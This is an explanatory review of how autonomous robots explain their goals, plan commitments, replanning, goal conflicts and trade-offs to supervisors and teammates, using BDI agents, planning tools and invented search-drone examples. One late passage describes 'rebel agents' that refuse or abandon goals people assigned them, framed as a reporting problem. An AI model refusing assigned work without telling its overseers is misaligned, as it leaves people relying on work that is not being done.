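# How robots explain their goals and plan commitments to the people who work with them

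## What does a human partner need to know about a robot's goals and plans?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its own actions. These robots now search for missing people, carry supplies, drive cars with a person ready to take the wheel, and schedule their own work on Mars. All of these jobs require people to work with the robot. Explainable robotics studies how a robot can tell those people what it is doing and why. It draws on automated planning, the study of how programs choose actions, and human factors, the study of how people operate complicated equipment.

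Suppose a drone is searching one sector of a hillside for a lost walker while a supervisor a kilometre away follows its position on a laptop. Half an hour in, the drone turns, leaves its sector and keeps going. The supervisor can see where it is but cannot tell what it is now trying to do. It may still be searching, or it may have given that up to save itself. She does not know whether it left because of a failing camera, a low battery, a patch of red cloth on the next ridge or something else. She also does not know what it will do next, or whether it will come back to finish the sector. She needs to know these things to decide what to do now. If the drone has seen something, she should send people after it. If its camera has failed, some of the ground it has marked as searched may need searching again. If it is heading for a slope where a rescue team hangs on a rope, she may have to take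 over the controls.

### Goals, plans and commitments

A goal is a state of affairs that the robot is trying to bring about or maintain. Having the whole sector searched is an achievement goal, which the drone works towards and drops once the search is done. Keeping the battery charged is a maintenance goal, which can lie dormant for most of a flight. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey of agent programs, De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan give the example of a battery goal that becomes active when the charge drops below 20 percent. They note that programs typically respond to such a trigger at once, whereas an achievement goal can wait its turn. A maintenance goal that the drone's human partners have not thought about for an hour can therefore suddenly displace the task they are watching.

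A plan is a sequence or schedule of actions chosen to reach a goal. Usually more than one plan could work. For example, the drone could cover its sector in parallel strips or in a spiral. An intention is a plan that the robot has adopted and is now carrying out. De Silva and colleagues describe intentions as commitments to achieving goals, while Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use the word for the currently chosen course of action. The second, narrower sense is more useful for explaining robots, because a robot can keep its goal while changing its plan, and the person beside it may need to know about both.

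Plan commitment means that a robot adopts a plan and keeps to it until a stated condition makes it stop or reconsider. A robot with no commitment would rethink its choice at every step and spend its time computing while its surroundings changed, but one with unconditional commitment would keep executing plans that no longer made sense. Rao and Georgeff wanted a balance, so they gave every commitment a termination condition as well as something to maintain.

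Replanning means replacing or changing a plan while the robot is carrying it out. The drone's turn may be replanning, or it may be part of the original plan, since a drone that flies in strips can swing wide of the boundary at the end of each one. On the supervisor's map, the two manoeuvres look the same for the first few seconds.

### How a belief-desire-intention program decides

Much of the research on explaining goals and plans concerns one type of program, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described practical reasoning as deciding what to bring about and then deciding how. A BDI agent decides using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are its stored information about the world and itself, which may be wrong. Desires are the states of affairs it has reason to pursue, which for most practical purposes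 are its goals. These terms don't imply that the agent has a mind. Rao and Georgeff point out that a belief store may be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

The programmer also supplies a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be suitable) and a body of steps. A step can be an action or a sub-goal that needs its own plan.

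Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, wrote a small program of this kind for a drone that fetches objects and may suffer faults on the way. It runs like this:

1. An event occurs. A request to retrieve an object arrives, and the program updates its beliefs from whatever its sensors have reported.
2. The program looks for applicable plans. Five plans in the library have this request as their trigger. Three of them take off and fly to the object by different routes, and their context condition is that neither the sensor nor the engine is faulty. Another returns the drone to base if the sensor is faulty, and the last one lands and parks it if the engine is. With everything in order, only the three flight plans apply.
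3. The program adopts one of the three, which thereby becomes an intention.
4. The program carries out the plan's actions a step at a time. The drone takes off. Reaching the destination is a sub-goal, so the program finds a navigation plan for it and stacks that on top of the plan it has already adopted.

Then the cycle starts again with new information. If a sensor fault occurs mid-flight, the flight plan fails, and the program goes back to the original request and chooses the plan to return to base, which now applies. The simplest form of replanning is this switch to another ready-made plan. Researchers draw the possibilities as a goal-plan tree, which shows the goals, the alternative plans for each goal, and the sub-goals and actions in each plan. Each run of the program follows one path through the tree.

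The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design is appealing for explanation because people explain their own actions in much the same terms. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opens a window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. A BDI program can log its beliefs and goals and select from the log when somebody asks for an explanation. A robot that runs on a trained neural network has no such log, so somebody has to reconstruct its reasons by other means, and the stated reason may not be the real one.

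Even an explicit program may not keep the information a partner wants. In the agent language that Archibald and colleagues started from, the program discards an intention that can go no further, without recording whether it succeeded or failed. They added a status to each task (pending, active, success or failure) and an estimate of progress along the current path. They also added a rule that makes a drone send its position to a human teammate if it has parked itself after an engine fault. These additions are improvements, but the success status can mislead. Under the rules as written, a task succeeds when the program finishes the plan it adopted for that task. Flying home with a bad sensor completes such a plan, so the drone's retrieval task would be recorded as a success even though the object is still in the field. The drone also wouldn't alert its teammate, because the example's only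 alert rule covers engine faults. Archibald and colleagues tested the design with a model checker, software that examines every state a program can reach. The test involved no human teammates, so it shows that the program can produce the information, but not how people would interpret it.

### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is a person's working picture of how the robot decides and what it will do. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes this fairly stable picture from the situation model, which a person has to update from moment to moment. A drone supervisor's mental model includes the fact that this type of drone flies home when its battery runs low, while her situation model includes the battery's current charge of 21 percent. She needs both to predict when the drone will turn back, so she may be unable to do so if the robot leaves out either.

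Situation awareness is the human factors term for knowing what is going on well enough to act. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 at three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen soon. Scholtz illustrates these levels with driving in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, a 2002 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A driver perceives cars in front, behind and to the left. She comprehends that one has just changed lanes and is speeding up. She projects that it will probably cut across to the far lane, because its indicator is on or it has been weaving for the last mile.

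Researchers usually measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screen and asking participants what was happening. The questions cover all three levels, so researchers can tell whether someone missed a fact or noticed it and drew the wrong conclusion. This is a better test than asking people whether they felt well informed. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. An explanation of why the drone turned is of little use to a supervisor who has not noticed the turn, and many errors occur at this lowest level, perception. According to Scholtz, a study of pilots traced 76 percent of their errors in situation awareness to problems in perceiving the information they needed.

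### Matching what the robot discloses to what the person needs

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory asked what a machine would have to disclose to support each of Endsley's levels, drawing also on the BDI design. They defined transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their model, usually shortened to SAT, has three levels of disclosure. The search drone's messages below are invented.

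| What the person needs to do | What the robot discloses | What the search drone might report |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive what is happening | Level 1: current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Leaving the sector and returning to base |
| Comprehend why | Level 2: reasoning, and the constraints the robot took into account | The camera has failed and the search depends on it |
| Project what comes next | Level 3: predicted outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | Landing in six minutes; will not resume the search without a new camera |

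The levels of disclosure need not build on one another as Endsley's levels do, where a person must perceive a fact before they can comprehend it. Chen and colleagues argue that when time is short, an operator may be able to decide from the proposed action and its predicted outcome alone, and the robot can give its reasoning later. For example, a supervisor with a team on the rope mainly needs to know that the drone is coming toward the team and when it will be past them.

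A robot's reasons matter most when the person knows something the robot does not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review of the model, describes an agent that reports that its plan takes account of three constraints. The operator has seen an intelligence report that the agent cannot read, so she realises that one of the constraints no longer matters and tells the agent to ignore it. If she had seen only the plan, she could not have known that it was worse than it needed to be.

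The same review describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated robotic mule, a small ground vehicle that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of the mule on a display. Each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed basic information, and the others added in turn the main reason for the mule's actions, its predictions, and its uncertainty. People predicted the mule's future state better when the display included its predictions. They also understood its reasons better with the predictions than with only the reasons and basic information. Adding uncertainty did not improve awareness further, and reported workload did not differ between versions. The effects on awareness were modest, at around 6 percent of the variation in scores. The second finding is hard to reconcile with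 a one-to-one match between kinds of disclosure and kinds of awareness. Perhaps knowing where a plan leads helps people understand its purpose. The displays also did not fully separate the levels of information, since even the most basic one showed the strongest current influence on the mule's reasoning.

When the information arrives also matters. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, a backward-looking account of the reasoning behind an action or recommendation. The committee thinks that in fast-moving work, people will decide mostly from the real-time display, and explanations will mostly improve their mental model of the system for next time. The robot has to save long explanations for a quiet period, before the decision or after the action. How much of this applies depends on the person.

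### Supervisors, teammates, safety drivers and bystanders

A supervisor monitors the robot and decides whether somebody should intervene. She can use an explanation to decide whether to change the mission, call the robot back or leave it alone, and she normally receives it on a screen. She may have seconds when a drone strays towards people, or hours when a distant vehicle will not move again until the next day, and she has less time when she is watching several robots. Some of her questions can wait until the job is over. Sado and colleagues describe a debriefing in which an exploration robot tells its supervisor which alternatives it considered, where events departed from the plan and how it adapted.

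A teammate works alongside the robot on the same job. In Scholtz's scheme of roles, teammates can adjust how a robot carries out its task but should not change the plan or mission, and they may have no special display. They are busy with their own work, so they mostly need to know what affects it. Archibald and colleagues imagine a person who assembles an analysis of a site from a drone's images and has to know whether the drone has finished an area before starting to analyze it. The drone's reasons for its route would distract this person, at least while the images keep coming.

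A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car, usually during testing, and takes over if the car is about to make a mistake. Scholtz's roles do not include this one. The closest is a supervisor, whom she compares to a driving coach with a student at the wheel, although her supervisor was to work remotely. The safety driver may have only a second or two to choose whether to brake, steer or do nothing, so a sentence that takes four seconds to read can't help with that choice. It might help before the trip, by teaching the driver which junctions the car handles badly, or afterwards. During the trip, a sign that the car has seen a cyclist is more useful than an explanation of why it chose the street.

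Bystanders have the fewest ways to understand or direct a robot. They share a space with it but have no training or display, and may not know that it accepts commands. They still need some idea of how it will behave, if only to keep out of its way. For example, a pedestrian wants to know whether a delivery robot will stop, but can use the answer only to decide whether to walk on or wait.

People also move between these roles, and one robot may have to deal with several of them at once. The engineering body IEEE accounts for these differences in its standard 7001, published in 2021, which sets five levels of transparency for each group with an interest in a system. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, users want a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, certifiers have to scrutinise its processes, and investigators have to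 trace the internal steps that may have led to an accident. An investigator can spend weeks studying a log that would not help a safety driver.

### What makes a setting safety-critical

A setting is safety-critical when a wrong decision by the robot or the person can injure someone, or destroy or lose the machine, before anyone can correct it. The person may decide wrongly because they misunderstand what the robot is about to do. For example, the supervisor of a drone searching for a missing walker might mistake a detour for a fault and recall the drone, which may delay the search by an hour. If the supervisor mistakes a fault for a detour, the drone may be lost or fall on someone.

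The IEEE standard covers safety-critical systems, but its scope is much wider. It includes psychological, societal, economic, environmental and reputational harm as well as physical harm, and it applies to chatbots as well as cars. For robots at work, the narrower meaning of "safety-critical" is the relevant one, and whether a robot fits it depends more on the setting than on the machine. The same drone is safety-critical above a rescue team and much less so above an empty field, although losing it there would still matter if it were the only one.

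### Explaining a goal, a plan, an action and a perception

Someone who asks why a robot did something may want an explanation of its goal, its plan, a single action or its perception. Explaining a goal means describing what the robot is trying to achieve and why it matters now. Explaining a plan means describing how the robot's actions are supposed to achieve that goal. A single action may need its own explanation because it looks odd even to someone who knows the plan. Explaining a perception means describing what the robot takes to be true about the world and the evidence it relies on. Sado and colleagues organise their review around a similar split, between what an agent senses and how it reasons about goals, plans and beliefs.

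A display can show a robot's plan without showing its goal, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype control station that draws a vehicle's possible routes on a map as dashed lines, which turn solid when the operator confirms the plan. The lines show clearly where the vehicle will go, but not why. A status panel that reads "searching" while the drone flies out of its sector may be correct, but it shows only the goal and not the route.

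Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, describe a user who asks a kitchen robot to clear the cups from the table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, leaving the cups where they are. The user knows the goal and can see the action, but doesn't know that the robot cannot open the door while its hands are full. Wang and colleagues asked 33 people in an online survey to rate how useful various explanations would be in six such scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave only the action averaged 1.53 and those that gave only the high-level goal averaged 1.59, while those that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. The participants were a small academic sample who read about a robot and never met one, so their stated preferences are weak evidence of what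 people would understand or do in practice. Still, the gap is very large, and a clear reason is that the low-scoring explanations mostly contained what people already knew.

Perception is the easiest of the four to overlook. A robot acts on its own model of the world, and Scholtz warns that this model may not match reality, because sensors and the programs that interpret them have limits. Suppose the drone reports that it is going home because its camera has failed and it cannot search without one. If the camera is fine and the drone has just flown into fog, the explanation is wrong. The supervisor could not tell this from the reasoning, because the goal is sensible, the plan serves the goal and the turn follows from the plan. She could catch the mistake by looking at the last few camera frames, if the drone had sent them with its explanation.

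## How can a robot explain why it chose one goal over another?

A supervisor who asks why the search drone went home usually has an alternative in mind, such as finishing its sector or landing where it was. Her question is contrastive, meaning that it asks why the drone did one thing instead of another, and the alternative is called the foil. A low battery is a good answer if the foil is finishing the sector, but a poor one if the foil is landing, since a low battery is also a reason to land. In that case she needs to know that the ground below was steep.

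To explain its choice, the drone's software needs information about the alternatives and the reasons for and against each. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs already store much of this information in their plan libraries.

### Desires, beliefs and valuings in a goal-plan tree

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm that answers contrastive questions, such as "why did you do X instead of Y?", using a goal-plan tree and a record of what the agent did. It extends an earlier algorithm from *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, which answered only "why did you do X?". The algorithm explains choices in terms of desires, beliefs and valuings, which are preferences for one option over another. People also cite valuings when they explain their own choices.

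The paper's running example is an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, which requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, another colleague, has decent free coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only when she is there. The shop sells good but expensive coffee. This time, both cards are available, the agent has money and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. Somebody then asks why it fetched its own card.

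In the tree, the agent carries out every branch below an AND node but picks only one branch below an OR node. The algorithm starts at the action and works upwards:

1. It collects the goals above the action. It leaves out OR nodes, because the branch the agent picked is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" tells the listener more than "I wanted coffee".
2. It collects the beliefs that made the action possible. These are the conditions on the branches leading to the action, and the preconditions of this action and earlier ones. It skips any precondition that the agent brought about itself, such as being in the shop after walking there.
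3. It collects the beliefs that ruled out other branches.
4. Where another branch was open and the agent did not take it, it adds a valuing: the agent preferred the branch it took.

For the coffee agent this produces six factors. A contrastive question then works as a filter. Suppose the person asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of the colleague's:

| Factor | Role in the full explanation | Kept when the foil is the colleague's card? |
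|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | The goal that the card serves | No, either card would serve it |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Makes the kitchen possible | No, it lies behind both options |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Rules out Ann's coffee | No, it concerns an earlier choice |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Accounts for not going to the shop | No, it concerns an earlier choice |
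| Belief: the agent has its own card | Makes the action possible | Yes |
| Valuing: own card over colleague's card | Accounts for the choice of card | Yes |

The algorithm drops the goals and conditions that lie above both the action and the foil. It keeps the reasons attached to the point where the two paths split, since the agent chose between them there. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about an earlier action if that one had surprised them. The shortened answer is that the agent has its own card and prefers using it to borrowing one.

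How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the person asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the two paths branch at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop. If the person names no foil, the algorithm considers every valid one, roughly every action that could have led to a different branch of the same choice. It keeps any factor that matters for at least one foil, so the coffee agent would again give all six. Across a thousand random trees, Winikoff found that the filter made explanations much shorter on average, but people did not always prefer the shorter ones.

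A contrastive explanation that uses the wrong foil can omit the reason the person wanted. In one of Winikoff's survey scenarios, a drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation takes charging the battery as the foil, so the drone reports that it did not charge because it was not yet at the station. The rescuer would surely have meant "instead of guiding me", and the explanation omits the low battery, which answers that question. Winikoff recommends letting the person state the foil.

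An explanation that only states a preference, called a valuing, may also leave someone unsatisfied. If an agent says "I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee", the person may still want to know why. A designer can label each option with its effects on things such as quality, cost and distance, so that the agent can add that the shop is expensive. This seems worth the work, since *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings.

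Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, use the agent's log to find when the foil became impossible. In one of their test programs, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't take one from the fridge. Their software finds the plan behind the order and the most similar plan that would have fetched a beer. It compares the two plans' conditions to find the one that wasn't met, then searches the log backwards for the event that made it false. Winikoff's algorithm would give the reason as there being no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan adds the moment when the robot reached the fridge and stopped believing that there was. The timing could matter a great deal to a drone supervisor, because if the camera failed ten minutes before the drone turned round, she has ten minutes of suspect coverage.

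Ex-Plan cannot explain a choice between two available plans unless the program logged why it picked one. Its answers can also stop too early. In another test program, a car turns left instead of right, and Ex-Plan's explanation is that the car no longer believes its route goes right. That explains little without the traffic report that made the car drop the route, and Ex-Plan can trace the decision back to the report only if the log links the events.

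### Arguments between incompatible goals

A goal-plan tree starts from a goal that the agent already has. Winikoff's algorithm can explain how the agent got from wanting coffee to fetching a card, but not why it chose to get coffee rather than recharge its battery. To explain that choice, the software has to represent the competition between goals.

Formal argumentation is one way to do this. A program represents each reason as an argument, records which arguments attack which, and works out which ones can stand together. Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski (2020), in *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents*, apply it to a cleaning robot that has found dirt on one square of the floor and a defect in itself. The robot can clean the square by picking the dirt up or by mopping. It can get repaired by going to the workshop or by having a mechanic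 come to it. Each of these plans is an argument, and two plans attack each other if they conflict in any of three ways:

- Terminal incompatibility: the plans contradict each other. The robot can't mop the square while it is in the workshop.
- Resource incompatibility: there isn't enough of something for both. The robot has 90 units of battery, while picking up the dirt takes 70 and the workshop trip takes 30.
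- Superfluity: both plans achieve the same goal, so doing both would be a waste.

The kind of conflict affects what a partner can do about it. A bigger battery would give the robot enough energy to pick up the dirt and still reach the workshop, but it would not let the robot be in two places at once. If the robot dropped a goal because it was superfluous, the partner has nothing to fix.

Two goals conflict only if every plan for one conflicts with every plan for the other. The mechanic's visit uses no battery and leaves the robot on the floor, so the robot can pursue both cleaning and repair, even though it has to give up going to the workshop. When goals do conflict, each has a preference value of at most 1, and the robot adopts the compatible set with the highest total.

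The robot builds its explanations from sentence templates. When asked why it did not go to the workshop, it answers that this goal and mopping have a terminal conflict, and that the workshop is less preferable. The wording is clumsy, but it does explain the choice. Other templates explain almost nothing. In one, the robot says it pursued a goal because the goal belonged to the set that maximised utility, which is just how the program defines a goal worth pursuing. In another, used when conflicting goals have equal preference values, the robot gives that equality as its reason for picking one of them. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues demonstrated these explanations on the cleaning scenario and did not test them on people.

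In *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents*, Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla (2023) began to add foils, the alternatives that an explanation contrasts with what actually happened. A P-contrast compares two properties of the same thing, for example why a goal is on hold rather than under way. Their method produces only the set of beliefs that would make up the explanation.

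### The smallest sets of goals that cannot all be achieved

Attacks between pairs of goals do not capture every conflict. Suppose the search drone has 100 units of battery. Searching the north sector uses 50 units, searching the south uses 45, and hovering as a radio relay for the rescue team uses 25. The supervisor also wants 20 units left at the end. The four goals together need 140 units, so the drone cannot achieve them all. But it can achieve any two, since even north and south, the pair that uses the most, need only 95. A program that compared the goals two at a time would therefore find no conflict.

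Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool that looks for conflicts of any size. It computes every minimal unsolvable goal subset, meaning a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan can achieve what is left if any one of them is removed. For the drone, the sets of three are the ones to check:

| Goals | Battery needed | Possible with 100 units? |
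|---|---|---|
| North, relay, reserve | 95 | Yes |
| South, relay, reserve | 90 | Yes |
| North, south, reserve | 115 | No |
| North, south, relay | 120 | No |

The minimal conflicts are therefore {north, south, reserve} and {north, south, relay}. The full set of four is also impossible, but it isn't minimal because it contains both smaller conflicts.

Suppose a drone plans to search the north, act as relay and keep the reserve, and the supervisor asks, "Why not search the south too?" *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for answering such questions. The robot finds each minimal conflict that consists of the proposed goal and goals the current plan achieves, then removes the proposed goal. Each remaining set contains goals that cannot all be kept if the new one is added. In this example, the sets are north with reserve, and north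 with relay. To search the south, the drone would therefore have to give up either the north search or both the reserve and the relay role.

Fouilhé and colleagues point out that either conflict is enough to answer the question. It may not be enough to act on. A supervisor who hears only about the reserve might waive it, then find that north, south and relay still need 120 units. If she wants to know how to get the south searched, she needs a minimal correction: a smallest set of goals whose removal makes the rest possible. A correction has to break every conflict, so it must include at least one goal from each. The drone has three. It can drop the north, drop the south, or drop both the relay and the reserve. The supervisor asked for the south *too*, so she wants to keep the north, and only one correction is left. A good answer would then be:

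"Searching both sectors takes 95 of my 100 units. I would have to give up the radio relay and the 20-unit reserve."

She can act on this at once. Perhaps the team has another radio, and the drone can land in the south for someone to collect.

The method treats each goal as all or nothing. If the drone dropped only the relay, it could search the north, keep the reserve and still have 30 units for the south, enough to search about two thirds of that sector. That may be the best compromise, but the software won't find it unless somebody has listed a partial search as a separate goal. The arithmetic is also simpler than in most real planning. The number of units needed to search the south may depend on whether the drone is already nearby, so the software has to look for a plan for each combination of goals it tests instead of adding up fixed amounts.

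The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, a task with 19 goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, so the software has to select or summarise them. They used a language model for this and for interpreting people's questions, while a conventional planner computed the conflicts. The model correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91 of 100 sampled questions. They did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were correct, which would be a greater concern for a robot at work.

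Naming the goals that clash does not explain why they clash. In Eifler and Hoffmann's example, two trucks, each with three units of fuel, deliver packages around a small town. A user who asks why the plan doesn't avoid a certain road learns that avoiding it would mean two packages could not travel in the same truck, but learns nothing about fuel. Such an explanation is even less informative when a single goal is impossible by itself, because the minimal conflict is then just that goal. For these cases, *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) proposes finding a situation that every successful plan must pass through and showing that the robot cannot reach it. A drone might report that every route to the south sector crosses the ridge, and that it cannot cross the ridge in this wind.

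The evidence that conflict explanations help people comes from planning tasks on a screen, with no robot involved. Eifler and Hoffmann tested their explanations on six planning researchers from their own group. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 out of 14 points, in about six rounds of planning on average. Of the other three, one gave up, and two used all ten rounds and averaged 8.5 points. Fouilhé and colleagues had 131 members of the public plan a parent's afternoon. Those who got explanations through a language model averaged 20.8 out of 27 points, about the same as the 20.5 for those who got fixed templates. Everyone in that study received explanations, so it can't show whether explanations helped, but the team cites an earlier study in which they were more effective than no explanations.

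### Turning probabilities and rewards into a stated trade-off

The conflict analysis shows that the drone could not do everything. It doesn't show why the drone kept the relay and the reserve when it could have searched both sectors. Many robots make such choices by estimating how likely each outcome is, multiplying by a weight for how good or bad it would be, and adding up the results. Suppose the drone's designers gave 100 points for finding the walker, 10 for providing the relay, and minus 60 for losing the drone:

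| | North, relay and reserve | North and south only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the walker | 30% | 50% |
| Radio relay | Yes | No |
| Chance of losing the drone | 2% | 20% |
| Expected score | 30 + 10 − 1.2 = 38.8 | 50 − 12 = 38.0 |

The drone picks the left-hand plan. To state the trade-off, it has to compare the two plans one consequence at a time. The left-hand plan lowers the chance of finding the walker by 20 percentage points, but it keeps the relay and cuts the risk of losing the drone from 20 to 2 percent. Under the designers' scoring, the drone gives up 20 points and gains 20.8.

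Suppose the drone explains its choice by saying, "I did not search the south because keeping the relay and getting home safely were more important." This is true, but the supervisor can't tell from it that the decision was nearly a tie. If the risk of losing the drone in the longer search were 18 percent, the drone would have chosen the other plan. Nor can she tell that the designers valued the drone more than half as much as finding a person, which she might well overrule if she knew. The drone would do better to give the probabilities, say that the choice was close, and name what would reverse it: "Searching both sectors would raise the chance of finding the walker from 30 to 50 percent, but it would leave you without a radio relay and carry a one-in-five risk of losing me. The choice was close. If you can accept losing me, I should search both."

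To produce such a statement, the planner must keep a separate running total for each consequence. Many planners need only the final score to choose, and nobody can recover the separate totals from a score of 38.8. Any error in the probabilities also makes the statement less accurate, so if the 20 percent is a guess, the supervisor should know that.

Published systems lose information in a similar way. The cleaning robot's preference values were 0.8 for mopping, 0.75 for picking up dirt and 0.6 for going to the workshop. Its templates describe mopping as "more preferable" than either of the others, though only the choice between mopping and picking up dirt was close. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot whose user asks for "a drink". The robot makes a plan for each drink on offer, compares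 the plans by cost, expected time and number of tasks, and narrates the differences. Its knowledge base stores the figures for each plan, but the relation "is faster than" is the same whether the gap is a second or an hour. The robot can also use the comparison to ask the user which drink they want, which is often better than justifying a guess.

An explanation in words can leave out the type of rule a robot used, as well as the amounts. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare robot with six possible actions, among them charging its battery, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer. The robot scores every action on seven duties, such as minimising harm and respecting the patient's autonomy, then ranks the actions using a principle that a learning program derived from ethicists'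 judgments of example cases. The principle contains several sets of minimum differences, with one minimum for each duty. One action is preferable to another if, under at least one set, its score on every duty exceeds the other's by at least the minimum, which can be negative. Within a set, a high score on one duty cannot make up for missing the minimum on another, whereas in a weighted sum enough good on one duty can make up for any harm on another. The sentence "preventing harm mattered more" could describe either rule, even though robots using the two rules would behave differently the next time.

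The original robot could not explain its choices because the principle, the cases behind it and the decision tree that assigned the scores were all implicit in the program. Liao and colleagues wrote these out as logical rules and arguments, so an explanation can cite the scores and the clause of the principle that decided the choice.

Sometimes a robot keeps a goal because of its rules rather than the weights on its goals. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) combines a BDI agent with a planner for uncertain situations, and gives each goal a level of desire that can rise over time. Under one of its strategies, the agent cannot adopt a goal that is incompatible with its current one, and never drops its only goal. It can therefore keep working on a goal that is going badly while its desire for another goal keeps rising. If someone asked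 such a robot why it was still pursuing that goal, the true answer would be that its rules don't let it drop its only goal, not that the goal matters most.

### Robots that form new goals or refuse assigned ones

Some robots also form goals while they work, an ability that researchers call goal reasoning. Sado and colleagues describe a common design for it, goal-driven autonomy. Along with each plan, the planner produces expectations of what the robot should observe while carrying it out. A controller compares these expectations with what the robot actually observes. When they don't match, the controller looks for an explanation, forms a new goal if one seems needed, and decides what to do with its existing goals. A system called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) does this in simulation. It finds explanations by abduction, which means reasoning back from an observation to a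 hidden fact that would account for it.

An explanation in this sense is a hypothesis about the world. ARTUE needs one to choose its next goal, even if it reports to nobody, and a human partner needs the same hypothesis. Suppose the drone expects bare rock and its camera shows a patch of red. It infers that this may be the walker's jacket, forms the goal of taking a closer look, and suspends the search of its sector. If it reports only the new goal, the supervisor can't check its reasoning. If it also sends the picture and its guess, she may be able to reply that the red patch is a tarpaulin the rescue team left there that morning. She also needs to know that the search is suspended, since part of the sector is still unsearched and somebody may be relying on the drone to finish it.

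A robot may also refuse a goal that a person has assigned, or abandon it in favour of another. Researchers call such robots rebel agents, though the refusal may be as ordinary as declining to fly into a storm. The most urgent thing for the partner is to learn that the robot isn't doing the job. A supervisor who believes that the drone is searching the south will not send anyone else there. What she needs after that depends on why the robot refused:

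- If it cannot achieve the goal along with its others, she needs the conflict and a correction, as in the battery example.
- If it could but rates something else higher, she needs the trade-off, because she may have the authority to set the priorities differently.
- If a rule forbids it, she needs to know which rule, and whether anyone can lift it.

This list is based on what the supervisor has to decide next, not on experiments. Existing designs include parts of it. When a patient refuses medication, Liao and colleagues' eldercare robot first warns the patient that it will notify an overseer, and notifies the overseer only if the patient still does not respond well. The patient learns about a goal they may not share while they can still influence what the robot does.

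A robot can sometimes resolve a conflict without explaining its goals. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019) proposes that agents with conflicting aims work through the conflict in stages. Each agent first reconsiders its own beliefs by analysing the justifications for them. If the conflict remains, the agents share parts of their planned actions, which may be enough to resolve it. For example, a drone might only need to announce that it will pass behind the team on the rope. If the conflict persists, the agents share their goals and ask each other for support. They negotiate over which goals to keep only if the goals are incompatible.

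### What each method needs from the robot's design

All of these methods rely on something that the designer has to build in:

| Method | What the designer must supply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-plan tree | The alternatives, their conditions, and a record of actions and of which conditions held | The foil is not the one the person meant, or the question concerns the top-level goal |
| Log comparison | A log of beliefs, goals and plan selections | Several plans were available, or the program inferred a belief without logging it |
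| Argumentation over goals | Plans and a preference value for every goal | Goals conflict only in threes or more, or preferences are nearly equal |
| Minimal conflicts | A model of the actions and their costs, and a list of goals | There are too many conflicts to present, or goals can be partly achieved |
| Stated trade-off | Probabilities, weights and a separate total for each consequence | The estimates are poor, or the wording hides how close the choice was |
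| Goal reasoning | Expectations for each plan, and knowledge of what could cause a mismatch | The robot settles on the wrong hypothesis |

A robot with a learned policy may have no explicit goals or alternatives to cite in an explanation. A policy is a rule that takes in the robot's current observations and returns an action. Engineers can train one, usually a neural network, by rewarding good results over many trials. Suppose they train a drone in simulation with a reward for finding people and a penalty for running out of power, and it learns to turn back when its battery reaches about 20 units. Nobody wrote down a goal of keeping 20 units in reserve, and the network may not contain anything that corresponds to one. The drone also has no list of alternatives to search for a foil or set of goals to test for conflicts.

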